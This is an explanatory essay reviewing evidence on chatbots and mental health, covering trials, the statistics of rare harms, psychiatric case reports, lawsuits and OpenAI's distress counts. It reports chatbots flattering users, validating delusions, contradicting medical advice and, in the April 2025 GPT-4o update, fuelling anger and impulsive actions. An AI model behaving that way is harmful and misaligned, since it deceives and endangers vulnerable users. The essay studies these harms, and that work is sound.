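Luettgau and colleagues built a filter to keep harmful advice from reaching their participants. They hired clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to grade sample replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), and trained a small language model to predict the grades. In a test, it separated safe replies from clearly harmful ones with 96% accuracy. During the trial, the filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply, the system discarded it and had GPT-4o write another.

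The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one such message.

The true number may be higher. The researchers reviewed only what the filter had flagged, so the 22 do not include people who received harmful replies that the filter missed. The 96% accuracy figure comes from a test that left out replies with the middle grade of 2, which are the hardest to classify. The filter also graded replies one at a time, so it was poorly suited to catching a conversation that gradually goes wrong while each reply seems acceptable.

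One in a hundred sounds low, but it is the rate for a single 20-minute conversation. If every such conversation carried the same risk, independently of the others, a person who had one each week for a year would have this chance of getting at least one potentially harmful reply:

1 − (1 − 0.0096)⁵² ≈ 0.39

In practice, people who raise dangerous subjects probably get a larger share of the harmful replies, so fewer than 39% of weekly users would see one, and some of those users would see many.

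The filter made little difference to the trial's average results, since it could have protected only about 1% of participants. It matters much more for claims about safety, because the finding that no participant reported harmful or distressing content applies to GPT-4o with a filter that ChatGPT's users did not have.

The trial also tested whether safety instructions reduce harmful advice. Half of the advice groups talked to a model with safety-oriented instructions, and the other half to one with minimal safety instructions. The researchers detected no difference in how often the two versions gave harmful advice. Harmful replies were so rare that this is weak evidence that such instructions are useless, though it is consistent with HopeBot's failure to direct suicidal users to help.

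Bad advice would have mattered, because participants acted on the advice they received. In the advice groups, 75.6% later reported following the model's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that much of the advice was undemanding. But even among participants who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the model suggested.

These results come from a general sample of adults who each had one structured conversation. Luettgau and colleagues left out intensive use and use in a crisis, partly for ethical and safety reasons, although they recognise that these uses have caused the most serious concern. They also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support.

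### Making a model friendlier

General-purpose chatbots differ in how much they behave like a friend. To study this, Kirk and colleagues changed the model itself. Instructing a model to be warm or reserved would have been the simplest method, but users can talk a model out of its instructions.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers, before it produces the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a reserved one. From these they computed a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes friendly replies more likely when the researchers add it to the model's own numbers at one layer. When they subtract it, reserved replies become more likely. If h stands for the model's numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the model continues with

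h′ = h + λv

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, at 1 it is very friendly, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Friendly versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner, the friendliness of the steered versions barely changed on a ten-point scale, while that of models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points.

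Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five values of λ, to emotional topics or British politics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. They call λ a dose, but it changes the version of the treatment, and everyone in the month-long study was assigned the same amount of use.

In the first conversation, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to like the reserved versions more. Most effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and participants liked the friendliest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at λ = 0.28, not far below that peak.

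Attachment developed differently from appeal. Users of friendly versions scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended. Over the month, this sadness grew in all groups, slightly faster with friendly versions, even as people felt less understood. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may reflect an ordinary reluctance to see something end.

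The researchers also looked for people who grew sadder about parting from the model while enjoying it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Using a friendly version instead of a reserved one led to one additional case for every 23 people. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, there was one additional case for every 11. But the classification counts even a slight rise or fall in a person's ratings, so it is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

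Friendliness had no detectable effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but a tiny average effect, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Participants who talked about emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who talked about politics.

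A second study, in which 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered questions again about a month later, helps to interpret that small difference. People who had discussed emotional topics all month were doing about as well as those who had talked to the model only once, and people who had discussed politics were doing better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the emotional conversations may have kept people from getting a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without directly harming them. This conclusion is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

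Some effects appeared only with repeated use. After a month, users of friendly versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a single conversation, the difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant. A single-session trial, such as that of Luettgau and colleagues, could miss such effects.

Steering changed how much the model flattered users as well as how friendly it was. In the researchers' tests, the model told users what they wanted to hear 37% of the time at λ = −1.5 and 89% of the time at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than participants encountered. The attachment could therefore come partly from flattery. This matters for any company that hopes to keep a friendly tone but remove the flattery, because the trial did not test that version.

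### Assigned use and chosen use

Rosie's heavier users were more anxious than its lighter users, and the trial could not show why. Fang and colleagues' trial also could not show the cause of its most widely discussed result, that people who used ChatGPT more fared worse, whichever group they were in.

The trial randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation. In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues report that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. In the March version, they had highlighted an advantage for the engaging voice. Nine groups and four outcomes allow so many comparisons that some will appear significant by chance, and the advantage was no longer significant after a correction for this.

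Heavy use may have harmed the people who chose it, but the same pattern can arise when a chatbot has no effect. In an invented example, 50 of 100 participants go through a break-up or lose their job during the study, and their loneliness scores rise by 2 points each. Thirty of them start using the chatbot heavily, compared with only 10 of the other 50, whose scores stay the same. The 40 heavy users become lonelier by an average of 1.5 points, and the 60 light users by about 0.7.

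Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start of the study. This helps account for people who were already lonely when they joined, although questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. It doesn't account for later events in participants' lives, such as a break-up in the second week.

Statistical adjustment can also bias a randomized comparison. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, examined the same trial and linked voice to better emotional well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But voice may have affected how long they used it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps most people talking for ten minutes, while only the loneliest people in the text group type for that long. Among people who used the chatbot for ten minutes, the voice group will then be less lonely even if voice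 had no effect on loneliness.

Guingrich and Graziano also found a correlation between how humanlike participants considered Replika and how much they reported it affected their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see it as humanlike, but lonelier people were not. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the desire for company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which then increases its effect on their social lives. The study did not randomly assign either the desire or the perception, so other differences between people could explain both correlations.

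Guingrich and Graziano's measure of impact also ignored whether the impact was good or bad. Participants rated the chatbot's effect on a scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4, so answers of 2 and 6 got the same score. Guingrich and Graziano write that the finding may be cause for concern, but a greater impact on this measure could be a beneficial one.

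To find out what heavy use does, researchers need to randomize the amount of use, or at least something that changes it. Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended some women's access to Mindsurf and found that the extra use brought no further benefit. This is better evidence about dose than any correlation, but it comes from a restricted therapy app that most women used lightly. None of the five trials in this section randomly assigned people to light or heavy use of a general-purpose model.

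### Paid participants on a schedule

The trials of ChatGPT and GPT-4o tested products that the public was using, so applying their results to general-purpose deployment takes less guesswork than applying results from therapy apps. Luettgau, Kirk and their colleagues also studied thousands of adults who had not sought treatment. Large average harm from a few hours of ordinary conversation with such models now seems unlikely. Kirk and colleagues could also attribute the growth in attachment to the friendlier versions because they changed one feature at a time.

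The models still differed somewhat from the ones the public uses. Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o their own instructions as well as the filter. Kirk and colleagues needed a model they could modify, so they used Llama 3.1, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Its memory held summaries of a month of short conversations. Memory had little effect in the trial, but the trial did not test a chatbot that had accumulated a user's private history for a year.

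Both research teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British population by age, gender and race, but this matching does not make the sample representative in other ways, such as the share of people who are psychotic or suicidal. Guingrich and Graziano accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% for previous work. Someone in a severe crisis is less likely to have kept up such a record, or to complete a conversation every weekday.

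Pay also affects how long people continue. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 91% of those who began the month-long study reached its final session. In Kuta and colleagues' unpaid trial, only 62% of the ChatGPT group and 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions. Keeping people in a study protects the comparison between groups, but it also means that some participants keep talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

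A trial that schedules five or ten minutes of conversation a day gives participants little reason to talk for hours. It also has them talk at scheduled times rather than when they need support. Kirk and colleagues' participants chose from 25 topics on weekdays, whereas a user at home may open ChatGPT at night after a quarrel and continue until the distress passes or gets worse.

Four-week trials are too short to show the long-term effects of chatbot use. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured was still rising when their study ended, and it could have kept rising or faded within days. Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy ChatGPT users whose conversations often contained emotional cues. Fang and colleagues' trial included few people, if any, who used the chatbot that much. Its participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the most active averaged less than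 28 minutes. Someone who uses ChatGPT for two hours an evening would pass the average participant's four-week total on the second evening.

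## How much harm a trial can miss

A trial could recruit the right people, give them the right chatbot for long enough, and still miss a serious harm because it is rare.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each user of a chatbot independently has a probability p of suffering a particular harm. The chance that all n participants in a trial escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is small, a trial without a single case is no surprise. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

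(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication, and advised using it for groups of more than 30.

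| Chatbot | People assigned to it | Upper limit if a harm never occurred | Cases per 100,000 similar users at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (generative) | 81 | 3.7% | 3,700 |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% | 2,830 |
| Mindsurf | 983 | 0.31% | 305 |
| GPT-4o for advice or hobbies | 2,302 | 0.13% | 130 |

These limits apply only to kinds of harm that nobody in the group suffered. For example, they don't apply to suicidal thoughts among Therabot's users, because staff had to step in when some users had them. Mindsurf's limit is slightly too low for people who use the app. Angelucci and colleagues report that 87% of the women with access downloaded it and 95% of those used it, which leaves about 810 users and a limit of 0.37%.

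The rule also does not account for time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The upper limit is one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and still cause no cases among these patients.

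Chatbot trials cover far less time. Therabot's 106 users had four weeks of treatment each, about eight person-years in all. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* puts the average international suicide rate at 13 per 100,000 people a year, and suggests a rate about three times as high for people with less severe depression. At that higher rate, the chance of a suicide in eight person-years would be 0.3%. If Therabot had made suicide ten times as likely, the chance of seeing one during treatment would have been only about 3%.

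### Detecting an increase

Most of the harms that people fear from chatbots also happen without them, so researchers need to compare rates between groups. If p₁ is the rate without the chatbot and p₂ the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 people per group.

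| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

The ten trials compared in the two previous sections enrolled about 10,900 people in total, less than a quarter of the 47,000 that one trial would need to detect the doubling from 0.1%. With about 980 women in each group, the Mindsurf trial could have reliably detected only a tenfold increase from that rate.

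A harm too rare for any trial to detect can still affect many people. When Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial, GPT-4o had an estimated 800 million users. A harm that affected one in 100,000 of them would reach 8,000 people. The trial, with 2,302 participants, would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one such person, and a trial would need about 300,000 participants for a 95% chance. A rate of 0.13%, the trial's upper limit, would amount to about a million people.

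Having more users doesn't make the cause of a death easier to identify. If those 800 million people died by suicide at the international average rate, there would be about 104,000 suicides among them every year without any contribution from a chatbot. An additional 8,000 deaths would raise the total by about 8%, and it might be impossible to tell from an individual death whether a chatbot had contributed.

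### People who get worse while the average improves

Average scores can hide harms much more common than these. Counting the participants who deteriorated can help reveal them. Luettgau and colleagues did this with two-question versions of the depression and anxiety questionnaires, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted people whose score rose from below 3 to 3 or more, the threshold for likely illness, and separately counted those whose score rose by at least 2 points.

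Two to three weeks after the conversation, about 6% to 8% of participants in each group had deteriorated. GPT-4o may not have harmed them, since some people get worse in any three-week period and answers to such short questionnaires fluctuate. The rates were similar whether people had talked about a personal problem or a hobby, which suggests that asking for advice did not cause the deterioration. But if the trial's nine groups were about equal in size, only about 256 people talked about hobbies, and the trial could easily have missed a true difference of three percentage points.

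The Mindsurf trial had a group without a chatbot, but its net result could still hide large harms. Of every 1,000 women, 73 were severely depressed with the app, compared with about 100 without it. These figures would be possible even if the app caused all 73 cases, provided it also prevented all of the roughly 100 that would have occurred without it.

Angelucci and colleagues have evidence against anything so extreme. They estimated how much each woman benefited based on her characteristics at the start of the trial, and every estimate was positive. Women with the worst mental health at the start gained the most. The app is therefore unlikely to have harmed a large group that the baseline survey could identify, such as the most distressed or the poorest women. The method can't detect harm that depends on something the researchers did not measure, and a history of psychosis is not among the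 characteristics they list.

Asking about a history of psychosis would have helped only a little. If 50 of the women with access had such a history and none came to harm, the rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. Hammad and colleagues recommend examining safety separately in groups that may react differently, but dividing participants this way leaves fewer people in each group.

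### Events that never reach the record

These calculations assume that researchers learn of every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

How much harm a trial records depends heavily on whom researchers ask and when. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial at a children's hospital that compared a chatbot with group therapy. It recorded four adverse events, two in each group. Researchers learned of three through scheduled conversations with parents, and one family reported the fourth unprompted. They learned of both events in the chatbot group, worsening anxiety and intrusive thoughts, at the eight-week check-in, after the adolescents had lost access to the chatbot. The researchers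 judged that neither the chatbot nor the therapy had caused any of the events. A trial that relied on the adolescents' own reports and ended when treatment did might have recorded none for the chatbot. The Woebot trial by Campellone and colleagues had no follow-up after its two weeks of treatment.

Automatic detection has different weaknesses. The adolescents' chatbot raised three alarms over users' messages. One user wanted help for a friend, another wanted to make sure they would receive a gift card, and the third had written about "dyed" hair. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. Such alarms help protect people during a study, but they are a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

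False alarms can also hide a real difference. Suppose 8% of the people in each group trigger a false alarm, and another 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of the other are actually harmed. The trial would then have to distinguish 8.1% from 8.2%, and the number of people needed per group would rise from 23,500 to almost 1.2 million.

Self-report misses harm that people do not recognise. Someone becoming delusional may see nothing to report, and bad advice can look good to the person receiving it. The absence of complaints in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is therefore weaker evidence than their review of the model's flagged messages.

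The most seriously affected people may also stop answering. In the Mindsurf trial, 95% of the women completed the survey after one month but only 82% after six. Since dropout was similar with and without the app, about 177 women with access did not complete the last survey. If ten of them had been severe cases, the final results would not have included them. Missing answers were a bigger problem for the weekly mood questions, because non-response was 9 percentage points higher among women with the app. Angelucci and colleagues therefore calculated how much the missing answers could have changed the result on mood.

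Researchers also disagree about what counts as an adverse event. Olisaeloka and colleagues use the term for the faulty replies that staff corrected during the Therabot trial. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, says the same trial "noted no adverse events". The two descriptions are compatible if Olisaeloka and colleagues count a bad reply as an adverse event and the pilot study counts only an injury to the user.

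At the opposite extreme, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial in which researchers asked participants about adverse events of any kind every week for six weeks and compared the totals in the two groups. Hammad and colleagues note that US drug regulators recommend the same approach for events that are common in the patients under study even without the drug.

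### A harm that emerged from 24 trials

Antidepressants are a precedent for a harm that most individual trials failed to detect. Amid growing concern that the drugs might make some young people suicidal, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials involving 4,582 children and adolescents. The results, published in 2006, covered suicidality, which includes both suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour. Nobody in any of the trials died by suicide.

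Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant increase in suicidality by itself. Its risk ratio was 4.62, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 20.92, so the true effect could have been almost nothing or very large. Four trials had no events in either group. But across all the drugs and conditions combined, suicidality was 1.95 times as common with the drug as with placebo, with a narrower confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. The absolute difference was 2 percentage points, or one additional case for every 50 patients treated.

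The individual trials were too small. A risk ratio of about 2 and a difference of 2 points imply rates of roughly 2% with placebo and 4% with the drug. By the formula above, a trial needs about 1,100 patients per group to detect that difference reliably. The average trial had 191 patients in total. With equal groups, that means about two expected cases with placebo and four with the drug. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* adds that such trials usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal, which makes events even rarer.

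Later analyses have disputed the size of the effect. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* reports that one analysis, which included more trials, found an increase of 0.7 percentage points, or one additional case for every 143 patients. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites several more recent analyses that found no significant increase except with one drug, venlafaxine, though its own analysis of observational studies found a raised risk. Pooling the trials made the question answerable in principle but did not settle it. It also could not establish whether the drugs caused deaths. None of the 4,582 patients died by suicide, but that result is compatible with a rate of 65 per 100,000 over the length of the trials.

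Chatbot researchers could not yet repeat the FDA's pooled analysis of antidepressant trials. Those trials all used placebos, and the analysts had data on individual patients. Chatbot trials have used waiting lists, workbooks, book clubs and other chatbots as comparisons, and their definitions of harm differ, so combining their totals could be misleading.

Hammad and colleagues warn that adding together the raw results of separate trials can create a false effect. In an invented example, 300 people in one trial get a chatbot and 100 get nothing, and 10% of each group get worse. In a second trial, of healthier people, 100 get the chatbot and 300 get nothing, and 1% of each group get worse. The chatbot has no effect in either trial, but in the combined figures 31 of 400 people with the chatbot get worse, compared with 13 of 400 without it.

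### Common harms that trials have excluded

Defenders of the trials can fairly reply that most users care more about common harms than about one-in-100,000 harms, and that trials can rule out the common ones, as they have for some.

The Mindsurf trial provides the strongest evidence. Its lower rates of severe depression and severe anxiety are evidence against a net increase in either over six months among distressed women like its participants.

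The trial with weekly questions about adverse events rules out a large increase in everyday problems. Calculated from the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people with an event in the app group to 7 points more. The app could still have caused events in some users, but not in a tenth of them. This result applies to adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression who used a restricted therapy app for six weeks. The researchers excluded people who drank heavily, often used recreational drugs or said they were at risk of harming themselves or others.

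Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of general-purpose models ruled out more than a tiny average effect of a friendlier manner on mental health. Luettgau and colleagues' trial, also of general-purpose models, makes it unlikely that one conversation about a personal problem causes widespread deterioration that a conversation about hobbies would not. But everyone in both trials talked to a model, so neither could rule out a harm that was common in all its groups.

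A harm can also be common among people at risk but rare among all users. If one user in 500 was prone to delusions, and a chatbot worsened the delusions of half of those users, the overall rate of harm would be 0.1%. A trial that admitted everyone would need tens of thousands of participants to detect a doubling from that rate, and a trial that screened out people with psychosis would probably have almost no cases.

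## Harms and benefits observed in deployed chatbots

People excluded from trials can still use ChatGPT. Evidence about what happens to them comes from psychiatrists, lawsuits, company data and surveys, which also cover products and amounts of use that the trials left out. Almost none of this evidence comes from studies with random assignment, so it is usually unclear what part the chatbot played.

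### Case reports and lawsuits

*You're Not Crazy*, one of the first psychiatric case reports of psychosis associated with chatbot use, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping too little and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

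*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Substance use had brought on his mania, and a chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The chatbot could have harmed him even without starting the episode, for example if he trusted it over his doctors and delayed treatment.

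Psychiatric case reports are more informative when they include chat logs than when they rely on a patient's memory, because a psychiatrist can read what the chatbot wrote and when. The logs establish that deployed chatbots sometimes agree with delusions, but they can't show how ill a patient would have become without the chatbot.

The illness may also have come first. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the woman's case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so a night-long conversation with a chatbot can be an early symptom. This is called reverse causation, where the supposed effect, or an early stage of it, causes the supposed cause. Illness can also lead to heavy use that then makes the illness worse.

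Collecting more cases does not settle the matter. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. All 35 fall into one cell of the table that a researcher would need to fill:

| | Psychosis began or worsened | It did not |
|---|---|---|
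| Used a chatbot | a (the reported cases are some of these) | b |
| Did not use a chatbot | c | d |

The risk among users, relative to the risk among other people, is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Case reports count only some of the chatbot users who develop psychosis, and they do not give the total number of users needed to calculate a rate. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year whether or not they use chatbots. Among 800 million users, there would then be 160,000 new cases a year by coincidence. Thousands of reports would therefore be compatible with chatbots having no effect, and 35 reports are compatible with a large effect that doctors seldom notice.

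Lawsuits raise the same difficulty, and the facts are also in dispute. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. An advocacy group filed four suits on behalf of individuals the same day, after a dozen earlier ones. A proposed class action filed the day before concerns the collection of children's data.

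No court has yet upheld these allegations. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, which a state could prove without establishing how often ChatGPT harms anyone.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its safeguards for teenagers and its reminders to take a break, and by saying that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers, and the lawsuits are mostly about such heavy users. For example, it would hold if 99 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and the other used it for five hours.

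Court files and case reports also underrepresent benefits. Someone who calls a crisis line on ChatGPT's advice has no reason to sue and is unlikely to appear in a case report.

### What psychiatric records capture

Searching the records of everyone a health service treats makes researchers less dependent on cases striking enough to publish. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study in which researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the illness worse or might have done so. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six.

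The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but 30% of the 126 whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither percentage is a rate of harm, because the first counts everyone whose notes don't mention harm as unharmed, and the second covers only patients whose chatbot use a clinician thought worth recording.

Clinicians probably recorded very little of their patients' chatbot use. Nearly a third of the German outpatients whom Diel and colleagues asked directly had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, but chatbots appeared in the notes of 0.2% of the Danish patients. The Danish records start in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so fewer of those patients will have used a chatbot. But even if only one in 20 had, chatbots appeared in the notes of fewer than 5% of those users.

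Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the 38 cases the "tip of the iceberg", and there must be harmful cases that nobody recorded. But the notes also omit most harmless and helpful use, so a larger number of cases would not necessarily mean a larger share of users harmed. The researchers found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness. Clinicians have more reason to record problems than benefits, so the similar counts do not mean that help and harm are about equally common.

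The number of worrying entries rose over time, which Aarhus University attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The category of potential harm was also broad. It included delusions about a chatbot, though patients have long had delusions about radios and televisions. It also included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, regardless of how the chatbot replied.

The German patients' answers are better evidence of how people experience chatbots. The patients rated their experiences positively overall, though most of those who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful. This could be because chatbots do better with everyday worries than with emergencies. But the study surveyed only people arriving for psychotherapy, so it missed anyone a chatbot had helped enough to make therapy unnecessary, and anyone who had died or gone straight to a psychiatric ward.

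### Counting distress among ChatGPT's users

Only the companies can see what all their users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations contain signs of serious trouble. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* gives the size of the user base, which OpenAI's chief executive had recently put at 800 million people a week.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
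|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

These figures settle one question that the trials left open. People in grave distress use a general-purpose chatbot in very large numbers, and a trial that excludes them leaves out more than a million people a week. But the figures say nothing about how many of those people ChatGPT harmed. For that, one would need

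P(distress with ChatGPT) − P(distress without ChatGPT)

for the same users, and OpenAI's counts bear only on the first term. Imagine that 150 of 100,000 users write about suicidal plans in one week. Perhaps all 150 had these plans before they opened the app, and ChatGPT persuaded 30 of them to seek help. Or perhaps 120 had plans beforehand, and the other 30 formed theirs during the conversation. The count is 150 either way. It could even rise because a chatbot had become better at getting people to talk about their plans.

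The first term is also uncertain, because automatic detectors make mistakes. When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose 50 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users will flag about 95 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It also warns that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably.

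A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly number would be 1.2 million if the same users wrote about suicidal plans every week, and 62 million, or nearly 8% of all users, if they were different people each week. The actual number is somewhere between these, and a chatbot's influence on a smaller group over many months is a different problem from its influence on many people during one bad week each.

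OpenAI published the counts along with an update to its GPT-5 model. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It did not report how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so the number that remained is unknown. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans had been getting an unsatisfactory reply each week, 42,000 still would after a 65% reduction. Case reports from before October 2025 describe an earlier version of the chatbot, and the current version may be safer or less safe than they suggest.

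Besides analyzing the trial by OpenAI and MIT, Phang and colleagues looked more closely at emotional conversations by running automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used the voice mode with "power users", who had been among the voice mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence were generally more common in the power users' conversations.

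The differences were smaller when people described themselves. Among 4,076 users who answered a survey, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did, and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, which was at first the only place voice mode was available.

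In about 400,000 earlier conversations, where users chose between voice and text, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice. Speech may draw out feelings, or people may choose to speak when they have something personal to discuss. In the trial, where researchers assigned voice or text at random, the mode had no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. The two studies measured different outcomes, one by counting signs in conversations and the other by questionnaire, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that voice mode causes the emotions of the people who choose it.

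### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbots in public use can change overnight, and a company can test a new version on real users and still miss a problem. This happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more flattering, and the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

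In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, and the company released the update.

The test on users was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version of a product and others the old one and compares the results. When the company assigns the versions by chance, an A/B test is a randomised trial, and it avoids the usual weaknesses of such trials because ordinary users are using the actual product for their own purposes. This one failed because OpenAI looked at outcomes such as users' ratings and how much they used the product, both of which flattery tends to improve. Kirk and colleagues'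 participants likewise preferred moderately friendly versions of Llama that did not improve their mental health.

OpenAI withdrew the new version because of how the model wrote, and its account contains no figures on users' health, so the withdrawal is not evidence that anyone became ill. An effect on health would also have been hard to detect, because most users had the new version for a few days at most.

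### Comparing people who chose their own use

Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist or a lawyer, including those who are doing well. Their main weakness is confounding, which occurs when something else, such as losing a job, affects both chatbot use and the outcome.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Heavier use at first appeared to be associated with greater well-being, and people who used the service intensively and found this meaningful tended to do well. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intensive use was associated with lower well-being, especially for those who came for companionship.

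If this difference is causal, the size of a person's social circle is an effect modifier, and a trial whose participants have plenty of friends would give too favourable an impression of companion chatbots. But the survey measured use and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made isolated people unhappy or whether the unhappiest of them used it most. Everyone surveyed used Character.AI, so the survey also cannot show how the isolated users would have felt without it. Given these limits, the data support no claim stronger than the headline's "may worsen".

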